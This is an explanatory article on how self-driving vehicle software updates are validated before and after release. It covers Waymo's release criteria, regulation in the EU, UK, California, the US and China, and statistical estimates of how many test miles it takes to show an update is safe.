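# Safety validation of autonomous vehicle driving policies updated during deployment

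## How driving software changes after launch and how it is checked

Self-driving vehicles receive new driving software while they are in service. The developer studies records of how the vehicles drive, changes the software, and sends the new version to the fleet, often over a wireless link. Because a new version can introduce faults as well as repair them, the developer has to check it before release and keep checking it afterwards. Engineers call this work safety validation. The industry usually defines "safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk, so software can be considered safe even though some risk remains.

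### Automated driving and its levels

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task. That task includes steering, braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The definition comes from SAE International, an engineers' association whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) supplies much of the field's vocabulary. The document distinguishes six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to which jobs the human and the machine each do. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs.

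At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a traffic jam assistant on a freeway, where the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the ADS itself has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop if a part fails or conditions go beyond what the system can handle. All of this holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer has approved the system.

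When a bad update causes a Level 2 system to make a mistake, the customer behind the wheel is supposed to notice and take over. A driverless Level 4 taxi has no driver on board to do this.

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle over a data link, for example about which way to go when the software cannot work it out. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the distant person takes over the whole driving task. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says it uses only remote assistance. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), its staff can confirm what the vehicle has detected or direct it to pull over, but they cannot steer it, and the vehicle does not need them for anything urgent. Remote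 assistance may therefore get a stuck car moving again, but it does not protect against new software that brakes half a second too late.

### The driving policy

The driving policy is the part of the software that decides what the vehicle does next, given what it perceives and predicts. In a modular system, the policy is a separate component, the planner. A perception module detects cars and people, a prediction module estimates where they will go, the planner chooses a path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking.

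An end-to-end system instead uses one neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands, so the policy is more or less the whole network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the London company Wayve's system this way, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla and Waabi as taking the same approach.

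Waymo's approach is somewhere in between. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many small specialised models to a few large ones. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components are trained together, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features. A separate layer on the vehicle then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. That may well be true, but the same article points out that the argument also benefits Waymo, which has the biggest head start.

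The software's design affects how much engineers can check piece by piece. They can test a changed module on its own before they test the whole car, but retraining a single large network can shift its behaviour anywhere. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that fine-tuning makes earlier validation of a model obsolete because it changes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Waymo is less strict in practice. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo staff, describes an approval process that also uses data from previously approved versions where the behaviour is still relevant. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because engineers can use old mileage to spot trends and decide what to examine, but not to validate new weights.

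### The update cycle

At Waymo, an automated evaluation model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in logs from ordinary driving. Developers generate better alternatives for the flagged moments, retrain the driving model on them, and test it in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo states that it deploys the new version only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk.

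Waymo's driving model, simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it probably does make development faster, but it could also give all three the same blind spot. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", and it is not clear that a Critic derived from the same model removes that risk.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a more general version of the cycle. Vehicles save only selected moments, such as emergency braking and close encounters. Engineers link each candidate version to the exact data, settings and model checkpoint behind it, then test it offline against recorded situations. They release it to vehicles only after this testing, and the rollout is gradual and reversible.

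A release candidate is a frozen version of the software that the developer puts forward for approval. It may contain retrained models, rewritten code or both. If the developer approves it, vehicles receive it over the air or at a workshop. A correction that cannot wait for the normal schedule goes out as a hotfix, which leaves less time for the steps described below.

The training behind these updates happens outside the car. A vehicle could in principle adjust its own weights as it drives, which researchers call online learning. Ullrich and colleagues argue against this because each car's safety would then depend on its individual history, whereas the whole fleet should behave alike. They recommend offline learning with regular updates, which they compare to Germany's periodic vehicle inspections. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes a prototype vehicle that comes closer to online learning, although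 its training still happens in the cloud. A cloud system keeps retraining the vehicle's vision model on recent camera images and sending it back, using a larger model to flag the vision model's mistakes.

There is clear evidence that Waymo updates its fleet's driving software offline. Favarò and colleagues describe approval at discrete moments for a specific configuration of hardware and software, and a car that changed its own weights after approval would no longer have that configuration. There is less evidence about other fleets. Chen and colleagues use Wayve's system as a case study and describe changes after launch going through impact assessment, regression tests and over-the-air delivery, but they offer a template for a safety argument rather than a record of Wayve's practice.

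### One change, followed through the checks

Suppose the cars in a hypothetical fleet brake too often for cyclists. Whenever a cyclist rides past parked cars, the prediction module gives a high probability that the cyclist will swerve into the lane, so the car brakes hard unnecessarily and is occasionally hit from behind. Engineers retrain the module on thousands of recordings of cyclists who rode straight, and the new version predicts fewer swerves. The planner's code has not changed, but its inputs have, so the car will drive differently. The new predictions are worse for cyclists who swerve to avoid an opening car door, because the recordings contain almost no such cyclists, a gap nobody has noticed.

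**Simulation** comes first. Engineers can replay old recordings and compare the predicted paths with what the cyclists did. The new module will score better, since nearly all of them rode straight on. But the recorded traffic doesn't react to the new software. If the car no longer brakes, the driver behind would also act differently. Closed-loop simulation lets the other road users react, and engineers could use it to confirm that the needless braking has gone. They would find the car-door problem only if the test set included opening doors and the simulated cyclist swerved as a real one would. A mismatch between simulated and real swerving is one form of the reality gap, the difference between a simulated test and the same test on a road.

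On a **closed course**, the developer can stage the situation with a real car, a dummy cyclist and a real door. This could expose problems that the simulator misses, such as late detection or brakes that respond more slowly than modeled. Waymo uses its test tracks partly to confirm that hard braking in the simulator matches hard braking in the vehicle. But the developer can still stage only situations that someone has thought of. Track tests are also slow, and Waymo's 2020 account describes them as selective.

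Next, the candidate drives on public roads with a **safety driver**, a trained person who watches and can take control. This is the first check that can reveal problems in situations nobody thought to test. For example, the safety driver might notice that the car now passes cyclists uncomfortably close. If the driver takes over, engineers record a disengagement and can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. However, a road test is likely to miss rare events. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car to avoid an opening door once every 500,000 miles on average, a 50,000-mile test has roughly a one in ten chance of including at least one case.

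A **phased rollout** gives the approved version to part of the fleet first, under closer watch. Favarò and colleagues describe a plan that the developer fixes before each release, with limits on total mileage and on each city's share of it. Staff compare the results with the predictions used to justify approval. In the example, they should see hard braking fall as expected, but they are likely to see the cyclist problem only if the new version drives enough miles. If the whole fleet covers two million miles a week and 5% of it has the new version, those cars will meet a dodging cyclist about once every five weeks, so staff will probably not see the problem during a two-week rollout.

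**Field monitoring** continues as long as the version is in service. At full scale the same fleet meets about four of these cyclists a week, so near misses should start to appear in the logs or in complaints. In its 2020 account, Waymo mentions on-call engineers who can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour, and reports from riders, employees and the public. Monitoring has the best chance of finding the fault, but only after real cyclists have been exposed to it.

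At any of these stages, the developer can set an intervention threshold, a limit fixed in advance that triggers action when a measured value crosses it. Depending on the stage, the action might be a takeover, a blocked release, or a rollback to the old version.

### Dangerous updates, regressions and old faults

An update is dangerous if it raises the risk of harm in at least one kind of situation, even if average risk falls. Suppose the old version of the driving software had ten collisions per ten million miles: nine from behind after needless braking and one with a swerving cyclist. Over the same distance, the new version has four from behind and three with swerving cyclists. This update is dangerous because it triples the risk of collisions with swerving cyclists, even though total collisions fall from ten to seven.

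Taken literally, the definition may be too strict. If driving is divided into fine enough categories, almost any update will make at least one of them slightly worse. A developer therefore has to decide which categories count and how much worsening is too much. But the average alone is not enough either, because being hit from behind at low speed is not equivalent to being knocked off a bicycle. Favarò and colleagues argue for using both total rates and individual events, and Waymo's release criteria include a separate check for pedestrians and cyclists.

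The car-door fault is a regression, meaning a behaviour that is worse in the new version than in the version it replaces. Engineers can check this by running both versions through the same scenario. If the old version also hits the cyclist, the fault already existed and may have gone unnoticed because nobody had driven enough miles to encounter it.

A fault can also surface when the software has not changed, for example when the fleet moves into a city with more cyclists or when winter arrives. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain. The developer may approve one range of rainfall for the whole fleet, but the risk differs between cities because some get more rain in that range than others.

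Each type of fault needs a different remedy. Rolling back to the old version fixes a regression, but a fault that the old version shares needs new software. A fault that only appears on new roads or in new weather may call for a narrower operational design domain (ODD) until the repair is ready. In practice, the causes are hard to separate because a new release often coincides with expansion into new territory, such as freeways. Investigators face this problem in cases such as Waymo's recall over vehicles that passed stopped school buses.

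### The four outcomes of a check

Any check that ends in "release" or "do not release" can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Check passes the update | Check stops the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Update is dangerous** | Bad update passed: the new hazard reaches the road | Bad update stopped: the hazard stays in the test programme |
| **Update is not dangerous** | Good update passed: the fleet gets the improvement | Good update stopped: the old fault stays in service |

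Stopping a good update can do harm. If the update would have ended those rear-end collisions, they continue while it waits. A stricter threshold usually stops more dangerous updates but also more good ones. For example, if 10 of 100 updates are dangerous, a check might stop 8 of them and also stop 9 of the 90 good ones by mistake. Then 2 of the 83 updates that reach the road are dangerous, and 9 of the 17 that were stopped were good.

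Actual release decisions are less clear-cut than the table suggests. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets out a fairly mechanical procedure, in which a system that fails a prescriptive test is rejected and only those that pass are assessed for tolerable risk. Favarò and colleagues describe a looser process at Waymo, where no single criterion dominates. Approval there also sets the conditions of release, so a doubtful update can be limited to fewer miles or kept out of dense fog.

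A bad update that passes the checks may eventually show up as a crash or a recall, but an update that the developer stops never reaches the public, so nobody finds out for certain what it would have done. Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but they do not describe the cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks caught dangerous updates in time or held back good ones. A public record that consists mostly of failures cannot, by itself, show what share of dangerous updates the checks catch.

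## What developers and regulators require before an update is released

Developers rarely describe the updates they stopped, but some have published their rules for deciding whether to release one. Waymo says it has published the most. Most of regulators' requirements cover whether a company may run driverless cars, and few require anyone outside the company to approve an ordinary change to the driving software.

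### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews the readiness of each release candidate against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues describe. In *Safe to Deploy*, a blog post about the criteria, Waymo promises to give "safety-relevant software updates" the same analysis as its first driverless launch. Waymo itself decides which updates are safety-relevant, and the post gives no rule for deciding.

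Six of the criteria concern how well the car drives. For collision avoidance, engineers test the software in conflicts that another road user starts and compare the result with that of a reference driver. Waymo uses a model called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), which represents a sober driver already looking at the danger. Waymo sets the minimum score for a group of scenarios, not for each one, so the software can do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass. Improvements elsewhere in the group can therefore mask a new fault. For example, if a group consisted mostly of cyclists running red lights, a failure to avoid a cyclist swerving around a car door would have little effect on the score.

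Predicted collision risk is a broader measure. Staff estimate how many collisions of each severity the new version would have per million miles, and compare this with an adjusted figure for human drivers. They combine actual collisions and near misses, from testing and past service, with simulations of how events could have gone differently. Staff also compare the prediction with those for earlier releases and try to trace any difference to particular engineering changes, which is this criterion's most direct check for regressions.

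Waymo also sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and "strandings", where someone has to retrieve the vehicle, because a car could avoid most collisions by staying still. It gives special attention to stops near fast roads. Engineers translate traffic laws into testable requirements and track how often the car breaks the most important ones, per mile or per encounter. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo does a separate qualitative review of notable events from all the other criteria.

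The high-severity assessment comes closest to addressing rare hazards. Staff keep a list of situations that could cause serious injury and check how the software handles them. They also track how quickly new situations turn up, to estimate roughly how many remain undiscovered. This measure is sensible, but it depends on where staff look. If the recordings contain almost no opening car doors, a slow rate of discovery would be falsely reassuring.

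The other six criteria mostly concern whether staff have done the necessary work. Staff must complete hazard analyses for the vehicle and the service, assess weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and attach measurable tests to every requirement. They also investigate bugs found in road driving and simulation, assuming the worst plausible injury for each one. They use a risk management process to address gaps between what the car should do and what it does, and a field safety programme to monitor the service after release. Favarò and colleagues give four of these as examples of process-based criteria. The other two, cybersecurity and bug handling, also seem process-based, since staff satisfy them largely by working through a list of problems.

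A release can meet these criteria and still contain hazards that Waymo knows about and has accepted for the time being. When a requirement still lacks a passing test, staff assess the risk and track it if it is above "very low". Risks that stay above that level after mitigation become "escalated issues", which someone has to review, approve and resolve within a set time. This is reasonable for a large software project, because a company that waited until it had fixed every known bug would never release anything, including its safety fixes.

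Reviewers also see figures outside the twelve formal criteria. A "hillclimbing report" compares frequently measured indicators from one release to the next to confirm that a change moved the car's behaviour in the intended direction. For the update that reduced needless braking around cyclists, this report would probably show an improvement.

### Who approves a release, and on what terms

Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. Each methodology has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on how the candidate performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and also approves the targets. The company fixes or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, so staff cannot simply lower one after a disappointing result.

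Everyone in this chain, including the people who check it, works for Waymo. A separate team writes the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe. Another internal reviewer then checks that argument for bias. This separation should help against wishful thinking by the engineers who run the tests, but it probably helps less against company-wide pressure, such as an announced launch date.

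Waymo argues in its safety case that its release process, if staff apply it consistently and rigorously, will keep producing software without unreasonable risk. It does not make a new argument for each release, so the safety of any particular update depends on its readiness review.

When the board approves a release, it also sets four limits on how the fleet will use it:

- which driving conditions are in scope
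- how quickly the release spreads through the fleet and each city
- how many miles the fleet may drive with it in total
- how the company divides those miles between cities.

The mileage limit exposes fewer people to a fault, but it does not make the car any safer per mile. In the earlier example, the new version hit three swerving cyclists per ten million miles. Over a limit of 500,000 miles it would hit 0.15 of them on average, compared with 0.6 a week if the whole fleet drove its usual two million miles. The company gets the full benefit only if staff find the fault before they lift the limit. A cyclist swerves around a door about once every 500,000 miles, so the limited fleet has more than a one in three chance of not encountering one.

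During and after the rollout, the field safety programme assesses any new source of risk and can suspend the service partly or completely. The programme is also one of the twelve criteria, so reviewers have to consider whether the monitoring is working properly. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this matters because the company's confidence in a release comes partly from its predictions and partly from its ability to react quickly when they turn out wrong.

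### What Waymo leaves open

Favarò and colleagues publish their criteria without the numerical targets needed to apply them. One threshold, for prioritising dangerous scenarios, is given only as "X%". They leave the targets out because, they say, industry and regulators need to agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum values. They cite other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of its targets.

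No criterion takes priority, so the board weighs the twelve results qualitatively. Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one total. Two boards could therefore reach different decisions from the same twelve reports without either breaking a rule.

Some of the evidence comes from earlier approved versions. How much Waymo relies on that evidence depends partly on how much the new version has changed, but Favarò and colleagues give no formula for this.

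### Safety cases from other developers

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. Its top-level claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five supporting claims: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. Updates fall mostly under continuous improvement, where Aurora commits to evaluating and correcting the safety problems it finds. The framework covers more of the company's conduct than Waymo's criteria do, but it explains less about how staff would decide on a particular release.

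The safety argument that Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues made for Wayve's software covers updates more directly, through the impact assessments and regression tests described earlier. The impact of an update is harder to assess in an end-to-end system like Wayve's than in a modular one, so engineers must rely more on retesting the whole system.

Gatik, another trucking company, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case. Favarò and colleagues cite this as a commitment to validate the safety determination. None of these frameworks would let an outsider determine whether a given release should have passed.

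### Voluntary standards

The main industry standards take a similar approach. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case should cover and calls for developers to revise that case when the product changes or when experience on the road contradicts it. The standard does not set a maximum collision rate.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. The car-door fault is one such hazard, because the new prediction module works as its engineers trained it to. Developers who follow the standard look for unknown hazardous scenarios, try to reduce their number, and keep looking after launch. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, brings together guidance on designing, verifying and validating ADSs, including their safety in operation. All three standards can help a developer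 ask better questions about an update, but none sets a pass mark for it.

### The law in late 2026

Authorities differ mainly in whether they act before an update or after it.

| Jurisdiction | Before an update goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including EU members | The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects an approval; if it does, the authority has to extend the approval first | Authorities can check the update process and withdraw approvals |
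| Great Britain | Ministers authorise the vehicle; detailed duties on updates are still to come | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| California | The state approves updates that change the limits on a permit | The state can restrict or suspend the permit |
| US federal government | No notice or approval | Defect reports, investigations and recalls |
| China | The industry ministry approves new or updated automated driving functions | Recalls |

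UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in general. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must assess whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the update is released. If it does not, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the update. Because the manufacturer makes the first judgement, the authority may never see an update that the manufacturer wrongly considers irrelevant to the approval.

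Regulators are still working out how to track which software an approval covers. *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, from the vehicle rulemaking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists a 2026 plan for a numbering system that would link approval extensions to software updates. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal to add provisions on software identification and updates to several other UN regulations. Without such tracking, an inspector cannot tell whether the software in a car is the version the authority approved.

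On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for new rules specifically for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The article describes the rules as adopted, but the regulation that governs vehicle approvals has not yet been adopted. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

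The companion global technical regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It does not bind American companies unless the federal government writes it into domestic rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the technical regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. The approval regulation does too. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

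The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), each approved system has an identification number for the software relevant to its approval. The manufacturer must also give the authority its acceptance criteria, its choice of test scenarios and a description of its validation methods. European authorities can therefore ask to see the kind of information Waymo left out of its public criteria, although this does not make it public.

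The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is clearer than most definitions, but it could let through the update in the cyclist example. Total collisions fell from ten to seven, so if the old version was no riskier than human drivers overall, the new one might well pass. Manufacturers also have to cover critical scenarios, so an authority could still object if it thought of opening car doors as one of them.

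In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to authorise self-driving vehicles and later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It requires them to set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Much of the detail, including what a company must do when it changes its software, depends on further regulations. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

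California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. For an ordinary car, a company must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles before applying for its first deployment permit. It must also describe its safety case. In the earlier hypothetical, a road test of 50,000 miles had roughly a one in ten chance of including the dangerous cyclist.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that a company with a permit must get approved in advance. They include new areas or road types, a new vehicle model, different operating hours, and a top speed increase of more than 15 mph. For example, a company permitted to operate until 10 p.m. needs approval to run the same software until 11. For any of these changes, a company has to submit an updated description of its safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive at least another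 25,000 test miles. The list does not include new versions of the driving software, so a company can replace its software without advance approval if the new version stays within the permit.

The rules require manufacturers to certify that they will make updates available at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety. A manufacturer may not let a customer-owned car drive itself on public roads until the customer has installed the available updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. This rule makes sense if old faults are the main worry, but it also speeds the spread of any bad update that gets through the company's checks. Owners can then avoid the update only by driving the car themselves.

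The DMV has more power after a release than before it. It can cut the size of the fleet, restrict where or when it drives, or require a test driver in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company must then show how it has dealt with the problem before the DMV lifts the restriction. Waymo's Safety Board uses much the same restrictions when it approves a release, but the DMV usually imposes them after something has gone wrong.

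The California DMV asks for a description of the safety case and of how the evidence supports it, rather than all the evidence itself. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, and that no single standard covers every ADS. The department may bring in outside experts to review the description. Besides the DMV's permit, a robotaxi company must meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

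In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not approve driving software before release. If a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has to report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and offer a remedy. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is an over-the-air update. California requires a copy of the report on the same day. If a manufacturer introduces a fault without noticing, it has no duty under the recall rules until someone finds the fault.

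China appears to be the strictest of these jurisdictions, at least on paper. In 2021 its industry ministry told manufacturers not to add or update automated driving functions by software without approval. Read literally, that rule would cover every retrained planner. In 2025 the ministry and the market regulator also required companies to file over-the-air updates with the authorities and barred them from using updates to hide defects. A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

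### Overall judgement or public targets

Documents like these can show that a company has a release process, who is responsible for it and what evidence they consider. Investigators can also use them later to compare what staff did with what the company had promised. But a description of a check gives little information about how often the check misses something, and a careless company could publish the same twelve criteria as a careful one.

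Developers have a good argument against relying on one number. A car that meets a collision target may still block ambulances or drive badly around cyclists, and a target set for Phoenix may be wrong for a city with heavy rain. Engineers would also be tempted to tune the software to whatever test the regulator published. Waymo argues that only a combination of methods can adequately assess the remaining risk, and this seems right.

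Critics can still argue for making the targets public, because Waymo sets them itself, can revise them between evaluation cycles, and decides whether it has met them. Nothing in the published material suggests that Waymo has loosened its targets over the years, but the criteria would read the same if it had. Regulators who accept a description of the safety case may not be much better placed to notice. Even Favarò and colleagues expect that industry and regulators will eventually need to agree on minimum benchmarks, so the dispute is partly about how long the public should wait.

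In the meantime, Waymo could publish its predictions of how each release will perform, along with the road results it already compares them with. Figures for a few broad categories, such as collisions with cyclists, would let outsiders begin to judge how good the predictions are, and the company would not have to reduce its decision to a single pass mark.

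## How much driving it takes to show that an update is safe

Even if Waymo published its targets, someone would still have to show that each new version meets them. The most direct way is to drive the new version and count what goes wrong. This works well for common events such as hard braking, but testing a target for deaths this way would take a fleet as large as Waymo's more than two years.

### What a run of clean miles shows

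Statisticians usually model rare events such as crashes as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently and at a constant average rate per mile. If the rate is r, the expected number of events in n miles is rn, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn).

Suppose a new version drives n miles without a crash. Its true crash rate could still be high, because the cars may have been lucky. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, engineers look for the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

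e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For example, California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for a first deployment permit. Driving that far without a crash puts the upper limit on the crash rate at about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the US have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so a crash-free test of this length cannot rule out software that crashes 30 times as often as people do.

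The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but the chance of a death in any one mile is so small that the two methods give practically the same result.

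A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets are larger now. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the notice that opened an investigation in October 2025, reported that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 2.6 years.

Testing an update against the human rate of less serious events takes far fewer miles. People driving have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and for that rate Kalra and Paddock's method requires 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or about two weeks of driving for that fleet. For reported crashes, it requires 1.6 million miles without one, which takes less than a week.

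These are all minimum figures, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If one death occurs, the upper limit on the death rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that detecting a death rate 20% below the human one would take more than 11 billion miles, or over a century at two million miles a week.

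### Noticing that an update has made things worse

A developer releasing an update usually also wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of some event (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed.

Let m be the number of events the developer would expect during the test at the old rate. If the rate has not changed, the count will average m with a standard deviation of √m. If it has doubled, the count will average 2m with a standard deviation of √(2m). Using the normal distribution as an approximation, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the first average and 0.842 below the second:

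m + 1.645√m = 2m − 0.842√(2m), so m ≈ 8

However, the normal distribution is not very accurate for such small counts, and the number of events must be a whole number. With m = 8, an alarm at 13 events would go off falsely 6.4% of the time. The developer would have to set it at 14, and would then notice a doubling only 73% of the time. In an exact Poisson calculation, the smallest test that meets both conditions has an m of about 9.1 and an alarm at 15 events.

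The table converts this into driving time. The first rate is made up, the second comes from the earlier cyclist example, and the third is the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Old rate | Miles needed to notice a doubling | Whole fleet (2 million miles a week) | 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hard braking | 1 per 10,000 miles | 91,000 | 8 hours | 6 days |
| Collision with a swerving cyclist | 1 per 10 million miles | 91 million | 45 weeks | 17 years |
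| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 830 million | 8 years | 160 years |

A phased rollout to 5% of the fleet can show within a week whether an update changes the rate of hard braking, but it has almost no chance of showing whether the update changes the risk to cyclists.

The update in the cyclist example tripled the rate of these collisions, which is easier to detect than a doubling. Detecting it takes about 30 million miles by the same exact method, with the alarm set at seven collisions. The whole fleet would still need 15 weeks to drive that far, and would hit about nine cyclists in that time. A developer who waited for statistical proof that the rate of deaths had doubled should expect about 18 deaths first, though in practice staff would investigate the first one.

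Developers can also count near misses, which are much more common than collisions. This helps only if near misses and collisions rise and fall together. In the cyclist example, hard braking fell because the car had stopped reacting to cyclists who might swerve, so a developer who treated hard braking as a sign of danger would have concluded that the update had made the car safer.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from the old version's driving, and both versions drive the same distance, the new version needs roughly twice as many miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the rates for human drivers are also uncertain, because crashes often go unreported and the death rate changes over time.

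### Why the count restarts with each version

The rate in these formulas applies to one version of the software in one set of driving conditions. A new version may have a different rate. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, defended RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but noted that the argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software.

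Suppose a developer releases a new version every six weeks and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If a version drives its 12 million miles without a death, the developer can conclude only that its death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. After 20 such versions, the fleet would have driven 240 million miles without a death, but on the strict reading the developer could claim no more about the twentieth version than about the first. Restarting the count with each version matters much less for injuries and reported crashes, because a few million miles are enough to assess those rates.

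The strict reading seems too demanding for small changes. Correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger screen, for example, would not be a reason to discard 200 million miles of evidence. For a retrained network, though, there is no obvious way to measure how much of the old evidence still applies. Waymo reuses data from earlier versions on the basis of judgement. Accelerated simulation and methods that combine simulated and real measurements can also reduce the miles needed, if the simulator is accurate enough. The proposals below are attempts to calculate how much the old miles should count.

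### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical method does not use anything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the test results. When the test contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who chooses a prior for convenience may introduce assumptions that nobody can justify.

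In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require the assessor to specify only a small part of the prior. The assessor states how confident they are that the car meets an engineering goal, and gives a lower limit on the physically possible failure rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

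In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets it. The testing only has to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If no deaths occur, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that only just fails is the hardest to expose by testing.

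The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Every clean mile raises the odds slightly, because a safer car is more likely to drive a mile without a death. The number of miles needed is

n = ln(19/9) / (human rate − goal) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the method requires about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical result, and at 10% it requires 476 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a relatively simple backup safety system that engineers can verify by traditional methods. A developer who relies on one large network would find it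 harder to justify.

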